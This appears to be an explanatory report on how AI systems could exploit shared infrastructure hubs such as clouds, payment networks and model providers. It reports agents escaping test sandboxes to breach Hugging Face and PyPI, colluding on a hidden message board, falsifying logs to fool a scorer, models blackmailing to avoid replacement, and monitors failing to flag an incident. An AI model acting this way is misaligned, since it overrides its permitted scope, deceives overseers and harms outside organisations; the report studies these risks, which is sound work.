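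CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters, because large organisations are the ones that buy such software. Many computers crashed again whenever they restarted, before they could receive a corrected file, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Nearly all the affected computers were working again after about ten days. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights and estimated its losses at $500 million.

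### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

The fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, affected a single region, Northern Virginia, which is AWS's oldest and one of its busiest. Many customers' programs there use a database called DynamoDB, and so do many of Amazon's own services. A program has to look up DynamoDB's address in a directory to reach it.

Automated programs kept this directory up to date. On the night of 19 October 2025, one of them was running late and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another then deleted the old set during a routine clean-up. That left the entry for DynamoDB blank, and the automation could not repair it. The database was intact, but other systems could not look up its address.

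Engineers restored the address by hand in less than three hours. However, the system that starts new virtual servers also depended on DynamoDB, and its backlog had grown too large for it to recover on its own. Problems then spread to the equipment that distributes traffic among servers. AWS took about 15 hours in all to return to normal.

The outage reached well beyond Virginia. The monitoring service Downdetector received more than 17 million reports of problems at over 3,500 companies in more than 60 countries. Users had trouble with Snapchat, Signal and the AI search engine Perplexity, and in Britain with Lloyds Bank and the tax authority's website. Some customers had not chosen Virginia but relied on a supplier that had, or on AWS functions managed from there. CyberCube, a company that models cyber risks for insurers, estimated insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million. The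 range is wide partly because many insurance policies pay nothing for the first hours of an outage.

The two failures spread differently, so recovery differed too. CrowdStrike copied its error onto millions of separate machines, and correcting the original file did not repair them. AWS's customers lost access to a system they shared, and most recovered without doing anything once Amazon had fixed it, though they could do little to speed up the repair. Keeping a second copy of a service with another provider would have helped, but it is expensive, and both copies may still depend on the same security software or directory.

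Neither failure was an attack, and neither company's central systems were compromised. The incidents are good evidence of how far a fault at a hub can spread, but they provide little information about how difficult it would be for an attacker to cause one.

### AI model providers as hubs

The AI companies that rent this compute are also becoming hubs. A firm that wants a chatbot for its customers or an agent to process its invoices rarely trains its own model. Instead, it sends text to a model provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and pays for the answer. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that at the end of 2025 Anthropic received 40% of what companies spent on such access, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo invests in Anthropic and based its estimate on a survey of American companies, so the ranking deserves some caution. The combined share of 88% is less surprising, given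 how much it costs to train a leading model.

AI model providers can see much more than a cloud provider that rents out chips, because the customer's text usually has to reach the model in readable form. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. It had noticed the activity in its own service and closed the accounts. A company that only rented out the chips would probably have seen nothing unusual. This access also makes model providers attractive to spies and thieves, since one provider may handle confidential documents from thousands of firms. Some customers negotiate terms that bar the provider from keeping their text, which protects them but leaves investigators less to examine later.

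Model providers can also cut customers off. In June 2025, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic sharply reduced access to Claude for Windsurf, a company whose programming tool relied heavily on it. OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf at the time. Windsurf had to look for capacity elsewhere and temporarily stopped offering some Claude models to some of its users. Three months later, Anthropic announced that it would no longer serve companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based, although no law required this at the time.

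A customer can often switch to another model far faster than a chipmaker could replace ASML's machines. Developers can change the provider in their software in an afternoon, but they then have to test whether the new model works as well. Companies can also download open-weight models and run them on rented chips. By Fishman's second test, a model provider is a weak chokepoint for a company running a simple chatbot, but a stronger one for a company that has spent months adapting its agents to one model or needs an ability only the best model has.

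Common-mode failures are harder to avoid by switching providers, because they can happen before anyone notices. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The update had passed the company's tests, but the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged some of them in harmful ideas. It reached users almost simultaneously, much as CrowdStrike's file had. Nothing crashed, so there was no obvious sign of a problem, and OpenAI learned of it largely from users' complaints. The company began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

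If a hundred companies build their customer service on the same model, a weakness in how it handles misleading instructions is present in all hundred products, even if the companies have nothing else in common. A bank that buys from several software firms is not protected if they all use the same model. The bank may not know that they do, since its contracts are with the software firms.

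## How a misaligned AI system could use these hubs

The argument that a misaligned AI system might try to use these hubs has four steps:

1. Developers will build some capable AI systems whose goals differ from the ones they intended.
2. Money, compute and continued operation help with most goals, so such a system has a reason to seek them.
3. Hubs in finance, chips and cloud computing supply all three.
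4. Control of a hub also gives leverage over the people who depend on it.

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed the idea behind the second step, arguing that almost any efficient goal-directed system would have the same few drives. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), these are to become more efficient, protect its goal from changes, gain resources and avoid shutdown. Nobody needs to program them in. A system whose only goal is to keep a warehouse stocked has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot keep the warehouse stocked after someone turns it off. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

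### Objections to each step

Some gap between intended and actual goals is hard to avoid, because developers often have to reward something measurable that only approximates what they want. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, mentions an agent that was rewarded for seeing as few dry tomato plants as possible and learned to put a bucket over its head. He accepts such examples but objects that many involve very simple systems, whereas language models understand instructions much better. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it rejected his suggestion of giving everyone tumours to speed up research.

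A model's answer in a conversation is weak evidence of how it would act as an agent with access to real systems. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) describes a Chinese AI agent that diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Also, Thorstad mainly disputes a much larger claim, that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity. A much less misaligned system could still misuse a company's servers or bank account.

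His objection to the second step is harder to answer. An agent can have a goal without pursuing every resource that would help achieve it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the same point about staying switched on, which may serve one of an agent's goals but not all of them taken together. Even *The Veto Variable* (2026), which builds on Bostrom's thesis, concedes that an argument of this type yields "an incentive, not a prediction" if it does not show how strong the incentive is.

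Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis mathematically. In his sense, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of results. If one option allows everything that another allows and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to take the first. Money, energy and compute widen the range of results an agent can bring about in roughly this way.

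But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then the result may predict nothing. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option A lets an agent rule out one and leaves the other nine equally likely. Option B raises the probability of one outcome to 1/4 and leaves the others at 1/12 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers A, because it can rule that outcome out. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers B, because its chance of getting it is 1/4 instead of 1/9. Nobody can say which option gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

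A company's AI system would face a choice like this if it could secretly take extra compute. It would gain capacity but risk losing its access and its place in the company. Tarsney expects the thesis to predict much more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents with many powerful rivals. Today's hubs have owners, regulators and competing users, so an AI system trying to use them would be in the second situation. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect some systems to take modest amounts of money or compute than to expect one to try to seize a payment network. The motive can be as ordinary as solving a problem. Companies train models to push hard for solutions with whatever means they can find, as the podcast host Robert Wiblin points out, and extra compute often helps.

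The third step applies mainly to the most capable models. They need many data-centre chips, and a few large companies own most of those. Weaker systems may not need a hub, because they could hold cryptocurrency without a bank, and small AI models run on ordinary computers.

The fourth step fails for most users of a hub. Renting a server from Amazon gives neither a person nor an AI system power over Amazon's other customers. Whether an AI system gains any leverage depends on how it is connected to the hub.

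### Customer, intruder or installed component

An AI system acting as an ordinary customer would pay for a service and use it within the provider's rules. It could obtain compute or move money this way, but it would see only its own account. It would also have to pass the provider's identity check or find a person to do so. In 2025 tests by the UK AI Security Institute, models could navigate compute providers' websites but completely failed the know-your-customer test.

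Unlike a customer, an intruder may be able to read other users' data or interrupt their service, but only until the owner finds and closes the way in.

A hub's operator may also deliberately install an AI system and give it authority to act. The system then has no need to break in, because it already has an account, credentials and permission to use them. Access controls check only whether a user is allowed to carry out an action, so the hub's software will execute a harmful command if the system's permissions cover it. The program that deleted DynamoDB's address at Amazon Web Services in 2025, which was not an AI system, had permission to delete old entries.

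Banks, cloud companies and freight firms already use AI agents in such positions:

- **Banking:** In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that BNY, one of the banks at the centre of dollar clearing, had dozens of AI "digital employees" with their own company logins. Some of them checked payment instructions.
- **Cloud operations:** Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, introduced the same year, investigates faults in customers' cloud systems. A customer can have it propose repairs for a person to approve or let it make them on its own.
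- **Logistics:** The American freight broker C.H. Robinson said in 2025 that its AI agents had carried out more than three million shipping tasks, including quoting prices and processing orders.

These examples show that companies give AI agents real authority, but not that any of these agents is misaligned. The authority is also narrow. An agent that checks payment instructions cannot necessarily send a payment, and one that quotes freight prices cannot redirect a ship. A misaligned system in such a job could take only the actions that its permissions allow and that the people and programs checking its work don't stop.

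Companies vary in how carefully they set these limits. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI. Almost a quarter said they used AI agents at least moderately, but only one in five had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

Jackson also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are so tightly linked that a fault spreads before anyone can react. Payment networks and cloud services have both features, and an AI agent that acts in seconds leaves even less time to react. A misaligned agent's first harmful act might therefore look like an ordinary fault. Jackson forecasts that AI will make such accidents a normal part of business, but Perrow's theory does not predict how often they will happen.

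### METR's analysis of rogue replication

Early work on this threat focused on AI agents operating outside any company. In November 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an analysis of "rogue replication", in which AI agents copy themselves and spread without human control. The analysis describes a sequence in which a model begins running outside anyone's control, its copies obtain money and compute, they grow in number, they survive attempts to shut them down, and they cause serious harm. METR found no decisive barrier to such agents reaching a large scale.

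METR held this conclusion tentatively. No such population of agents existed to study, so it relied on estimates about markets and law enforcement. Finding no decisive barrier is also a much weaker result than finding that the outcome is likely, because several moderate barriers can add up to a large one. For illustration, if the first of the five stages had a 50% chance of happening, and each later stage had a 50% chance of following the one before, the whole chain would have a probability of only about 3%.

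The most serious doubt is whether such agents could keep up with legitimate companies. They would have to earn money and avoid the authorities while the companies ran better models on far more compute. Those models could also help defenders find and fix the weaknesses that the agents relied on. But agents trying only to persist would not need to match the leading models. They would need to find enough badly protected computers, and many organisations are slow to fix theirs. The difficulty of keeping up is therefore a strong reason to doubt that rogue agents would overtake the leading developers, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they would become a lasting nuisance.

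METR has since studied agents that companies install themselves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and information about how the companies used and monitored the models.

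The report concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security measures and monitoring. METR expected this robustness to increase substantially within months, so the finding is weaker evidence about the models of December 2026.

The companies could remove their private information from the report, and they could withdraw silently at any point before they approved its use. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor particularly relevant. The report is still better evidence than the 2024 analysis, because METR could examine real agents where they worked. Those agents already worked inside the companies' systems, so they did not have to rent a server or pass an identity check.

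### A rented server has an owner, a bill and a switch

An AI system that depends on a hub is exposed to whoever runs the hub. If it rents a server, a court can order the server's owner to hand over records, and the billing records lead to an account and often to a person. The owner can also turn the server off, perhaps without a court order. Amazon and several payment companies stopped serving WikiLeaks under informal pressure, and a cloud provider would have even less reason to keep a customer it believed to be a rogue AI agent.

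This is a strong reason to doubt that a system could survive as a customer, but it applies only if someone notices the system. A cloud provider does not normally see the content of its customers' work, and a customer that pays its bills and breaks no obvious rule attracts little attention. A capable system may also run on many machines at once. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that companies could turn off individual servers but that no single button shuts off AI.

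The operator of an installed component knows where it runs and can turn it off at any time, so hiding is not the main issue. However, turning it off also stops its work. A bank that uses an agent for a few routine checks can give those checks back to its staff, but a bank that has dismissed those staff may hesitate to turn the agent off even if it has doubts about it. This dependence would give the system some protection without it making a threat.

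Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models how much leverage people gain from an AI's dependence on them. In the model, humans and AI divide a fixed amount of resources. Let θ be the fraction of its output that the AI could still produce without human cooperation. Let γ be the loss that people could inflict on it if bargaining failed, as a fraction of its full output. Finally, let *x* be the share of resources that would leave people exactly as well off as before AI. An AI that does not care about people will agree to leave them better off than that only if

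*x* < (1 − θ) + γ

Suppose that *x* is 0.3 and γ is 0.1. If the AI would lose 40% of its output without people, θ is 0.6 and the right-hand side is 0.5, so such a deal is possible. If it would lose only 10%, the right-hand side falls to 0.2 and no such deal is possible. θ is now close to zero because people run the chip factories, power stations and data centres. Mohseni assumes that θ will rise as AI becomes more capable, and names two things that would end the dependence: AI that can do all human work, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing.

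In the model, if an AI can get what it needs from any of several identical suppliers, they undercut one another and none gains from its dependence. A small server company therefore has little leverage over an AI system that can move to one of many competitors. TSMC and ASML have much more, at least over a system that needs new chips. They might use that leverage mainly for their own benefit, so an AI's dependence on a chokepoint does not automatically protect everyone else.

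An off switch is useful only if people know when to use it. Mohseni considers a case in which people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If these AIs are not too common and lose little enough by hiding their ability, all of them hide it in the model, including the aligned ones. People then cannot tell from an AI's test results whether to halt it. This result depends on the AI valuing its continued operation, which is the disputed second step of the argument.

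### When a threat would give an AI system bargaining power

An AI system that controlled a hub might threaten to disrupt it unless people met a demand. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies to AI a standard model of why two sides in a conflict usually make a deal. Suppose the winner of a fight would take all the disputed resources, but the fight would destroy 20% of them. If both sides put the AI's chance of winning at 30%, the AI can expect 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% from a fight and the humans can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. Any deal that gives the AI between 24% and 44% is better for both sides than fighting.

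The deal can fail if the two sides disagree about their chances. If the AI puts its chance at 60% while the humans still put theirs at 70%, they expect 48% and 56% of the total. These add up to 104%, so no division satisfies both. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure and each side has a reason to bluff. His model is about AI systems that are collectively as powerful as states, and a system that had compromised one hub would be much weaker.

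A threat also has to reach someone who can grant the demand. An intruder can do damage in secret, but it cannot make a demand without revealing its presence, and the owner will then start looking for it. If an installed component makes the threat, the operator learns which system to turn off. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar problem for states, which find it hard to make credible threats when an attack would be limited or deniable.

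Credibility depends on whether one side has reason to believe that the other will do what it says, as a research agenda by the Effective Altruism Foundation explains. A system could show that it controls a hub by briefly disrupting it, but this might help the owner find and close the way in. People would also question whether the system would carry out its threat. For example, a system that runs in the cloud would damage its own supply of compute by shutting down the cloud. By contrast, Iran could close the Strait of Hormuz in early 2026 partly because its own tankers kept sailing.

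The other side must also believe that giving in will end the danger. Victims of NotPetya had no reason to pay once they knew that payment would not restore their data. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) expects people to have little trust in AI agents by default, because the agents can deceive people and their deployers can easily create or destroy them. An agent could bind itself to a course of action, but this commitment may be credible only to the extent that humans cannot intervene. An operator who can retrain or switch off a system can therefore undermine both its threats and its promises.

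It is also unclear what the system could usefully demand. A bank can freeze money after paying it, and a cloud company can cut off compute after providing it. People could promise to leave the system running, but they would have little reason to keep the promise after repairing the hub. Goldstein points out that an agreement about an off-switch is especially difficult because the agreement changes the balance of power. If the system accepts the switch, it has less power to enforce the rest of the deal.

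A misaligned AI system would find it much harder than a government to turn control of a hub into concessions. Iran knew who had cut its banks off from SWIFT and what they wanted, and the same governments could offer to readmit the banks. But an AI system would not need to bargain to cause damage. The NotPetya malware disrupted Maersk's terminals without anyone negotiating with the company.

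## What tests and incidents show about AI access to shared infrastructure

Until 2026, nearly all public evidence of how well AI systems could gain access to shared infrastructure came from tests in closed environments. That year, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations, mostly during tests in which they should have had no internet access.

### Renting servers and passing identity checks

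In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models had the abilities a rogue AI agent would need to spread. AISI's *RepliBench* divides these into four: obtaining a copy of the model's weights, installing it on other computers, getting the money or compute to run it, and keeping control of those computers. The best of seven models scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 when AISI counted only the hardest versions.

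The score is generous, because it counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

For *p* = 7%, the result is about 52%. A model could therefore score above 50% on a task it failed more than nine times out of ten. A rogue agent might need only one success, but a failed attempt at a real provider could alert someone. AISI also saw models stop early or avoid tasks they seemed to treat as ethically dubious, which would make them look less capable than they were.

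The models were good at renting compute and handling cryptocurrency but failed the identity check completely. AISI expected better image generation to help later models with that check. Its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 put the success rate on its self-replication tests at about 60%, up from 5% in 2023. Such tests are better at ruling replication out than at proving it possible, because a model that lacks one essential ability probably cannot replicate, but one that has each ability separately may still fail to combine them.

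### Breaking into simulated company networks

An intruder can enter a network without an account by exploiting a weakness in it. AISI uses simulated company networks to measure how well AI models find and exploit such weaknesses. The Last Ones, one of these networks, is the 32-step simulation that financial authorities relied on in their warnings. It represents a small, weakly defended network, and Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version succeeded twice as often. That version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed.

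AISI then built harder networks in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every completed run. The table's run counts for Zero Energy come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

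| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

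An unrelated fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, so money would not deter many attackers.

Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a real hub, because nobody was defending it. A set-up error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, so the result is better evidence about an installed component, or an intruder who already has a foothold, than about an outsider. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This makes the test a poor guide to what the public can do with these models, but a better one to what a model could do inside its developer's test environment, where safeguards are often off too.

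The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but it may not always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of the same result. All twelve runs also used the same network, which was not a copy of a payment system or a cloud provider.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber abilities, found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The model scored 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. The evasion score matters for hubs because an intruder usually keeps access only until the owner notices.

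By compromising open-source software, an attacker can reach many organisations without attacking each one. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a hub for the AI industry, where developers share AI models and data sets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two models, an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and meant to keep them off the internet.

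According to OpenAI, the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in a third-party program and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its production server processes and obtained credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they altered any public models. Altered models could have spread the harm to everyone who downloaded them. The Decoder reports that the incident also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

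The agents all installed software through the same internal OpenAI service, a smaller hub that helped them work together. OpenAI had separated them from one another, but they discovered that they could leave messages on the service, and some gained administrator control of it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

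The agents mainly wanted to get a passing score. Many of their tasks were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had found a way to produce correct answers, but they wrongly expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on a search for solutions to the tasks.

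Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. But of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. They reasoned that it would help the group's research into cheating, and they were generally inclined to help other agents.

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous transcripts, though it says the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates in scope, agreed on the questions with METR and could remove confidential information, but METR says it disclosed any important removals in the report. The exact counts are therefore less certain than the overall findings, which OpenAI's own account mostly supports.

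OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before the breach:

- **May:** Agents began leaving each other messages during training, and an internal team noticed some of this activity.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the test but advised that they did not need to stop it.
- **5 July:** After the shared service had crashed, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and fixed the flaws they knew about.
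- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed the tests. A day later, agents had a new message board and access to the internet.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, nine days after the break-in started and about ten weeks after the first messages.

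### Breaches by Anthropic's models and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found break-ins at three organisations. Irregular, the company that assessed GPT-6 Astra, had built the tests. A misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic left the test machines with internet access, although Claude had been told they had none.

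Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the company as real.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that the model had not set out to attack, and the model used the company's credentials to get into its database. PyPI's own security systems then removed the package. Lack of money had slowed the model earlier, when it tried and failed to get money for a phone number it wanted for opening an account, but it then found a free alternative.

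The victims did not report these incidents. Anthropic found all three on 24 July, though the earliest dated from April. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by the end of July had noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, about seven months old, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

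In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

### How much faulty test set-ups explain

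In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In a later assessment, it withdrew much of that explanation because the models had ignored or misread signs that they were attacking real systems. Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the test machines had been offline as intended.

Anthropic restarted the Mythos 5 run from different points and changed the evidence the model saw. With clearer signs that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed the original evidence, one piece at a time, to copies of the model that had not seen the rest of the run, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards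 continuing and that the model had pursued its task recklessly. The company also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

The July review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or one in about 23,500. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. These figures may overstate the danger, because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Still, the figures suggest that harmful runs were rare mainly because few runs gave the models an opportunity to cause harm.

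In a separate case, AISI reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during its testing. This case is harder to blame on a mistake in the set-up, because Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. AISI counted unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%.

OpenAI's impossible tasks were a mistake too, but its agents had to defeat real barriers to get out. Still, a model's surroundings greatly affect how often it attacks. In a test that OpenAI designed after the incident, models attacked infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Opus 4.7 also attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it had no authorisation.

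Operators of hubs can therefore reduce the risk with clear instructions and tight permissions, but they will sometimes get these wrong. Anthropic and a specialist testing company both overlooked an open internet connection for months. A bank or freight company that installs AI agents could easily make a similar mistake, so it would need agents that behave acceptably even then.

### Why every hub depends on cryptography

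Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. L'Orient Today's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos puts cryptography to the test* notes that online payments and encrypted communications depend on it. Banks use it to authenticate payment instructions, cloud companies to recognise customers, and computers to check that an update came from the right supplier. Ports and chip factories also need it because they exchange orders and install software over networks.

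Much of this protection relies on calculations that are easy in one direction and hard in the other. Multiplying 53 by 61 gives 3,233, but someone who starts with 3,233 has to search for the two factors. If the number is hundreds of digits long, no publicly known method can find them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. RSA, a widely used system, relies on this difficulty. Someone who found a fast way to factor such numbers could impersonate people and organisations that use RSA to prove their identity.

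A thief who steals a bank's secret key can impersonate that bank until it replaces the key. A weakness in the mathematics of a cryptographic method exposes everyone who uses it, however well they guard their keys, so it could cause a common-mode failure across hubs that otherwise have little in common. Replacing the method can take years, and an eavesdropper who has stored old messages may be able to use the weakness to read them later.

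Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two results that researchers obtained with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected systems in use.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to these standards by the first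 half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

US officials sounded unsure how large the danger was. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) quotes a notice of 2 December in which the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". On the same day, the agency and two other federal bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay report in *The world is not ending* (2026) that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets. Both descriptions could be accurate if the weaknesses are serious but hard to exploit. Outsiders cannot check this while the details are secret.

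The discoveries come at a relatively good time, because many organisations have already begun to replace their older cryptography. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), made this point about the July findings but added that it holds only if AI does not break the new methods as well. No public evidence shows that an AI system has used the December weaknesses against a hub. The laboratories found them by testing for such abilities, and they told the government.

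### No public case of an AI system seeking leverage over a hub

No public case shows an AI system taking control of a hub to gain leverage over the people who depend on it. The closest evidence comes from experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, in which several models threatened to reveal the affair of an executive at a fictional company to avoid being replaced. The models' leverage came from knowing about the affair rather than from controlling infrastructure.

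The real incidents partly support the theory that AI systems seek resources as a means to other goals. OpenAI's agents acquired credentials, internet access and administrator control, and Mythos 5 looked for money, but they did so to pass tests or complete exercises. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to avoid oversight. OpenAI's agents did tamper with records of their actions, and METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. These entries were small trials of a way to fool the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

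OpenAI did not want its agents to pass a test by fooling the scorer, so they were misaligned even without any larger ambition. Their behavior also shows that an AI system can take over a hub for a trivial reason. METR's inquiry did not cover whether the agents would have caused worse harm in other circumstances, such as with more at stake, so this remains unknown.

The absence of a known case is only moderately reassuring, because developers find most incidents by searching their own records, and a system that hid its aims well would be the hardest to find. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the company's three main incidents. The monitors missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led them to classify the incident as posing no real risk.

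## Checking where chips are and what they do

Indonesian officials had to raid an office to find out that chips were missing from Megaspeed's server racks. Chips could supply some of this evidence over the internet. Each advanced AI chip holds a secret cryptographic key that it can use to prove its identity. The time it takes to respond to a message also sets a maximum distance between the chip and the sender. More ambitious proposals would have chips keep records of their use, or stop working without outside permission.

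### How a reply limits distance

The check needs a trusted server, called a landmark, at a known place. The landmark sends the chip a new random number as a challenge. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the result back. The landmark verifies the signature and notes how long the exchange took. Nobody can prepare the answer in advance, because the number is different each time.

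The signal has to travel to the chip and back, so

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second. If the chip's reply arrives after 10 milliseconds and the signals travelled through fibre, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. Some links are faster than fibre, but no signal travels faster than light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, so the strict bound is 1,500 km. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours and the chip needs time to compute its signature.

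How useful a chip's response time is for locating it depends on geography. Singapore is almost 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan and further from the mainland. If a chip answers a landmark server in Singapore within 12 milliseconds, it is at most 1,800 km away and cannot be in Hainan or mainland China, but it could have moved to Malaysia or Jakarta. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there could rule out China only if the reply came within about one millisecond. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that several landmarks together can narrow down the location.

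A fast reply proves only that the chip's key is nearby, so if someone extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) deals with a possible additional safeguard, which is to recognise a chip by small physical differences from others of the same model. A fast reply also does not reveal who is using the chip or for what. For example, a chip in a Malaysian server would pass the check even if a Chinese company were renting the server.

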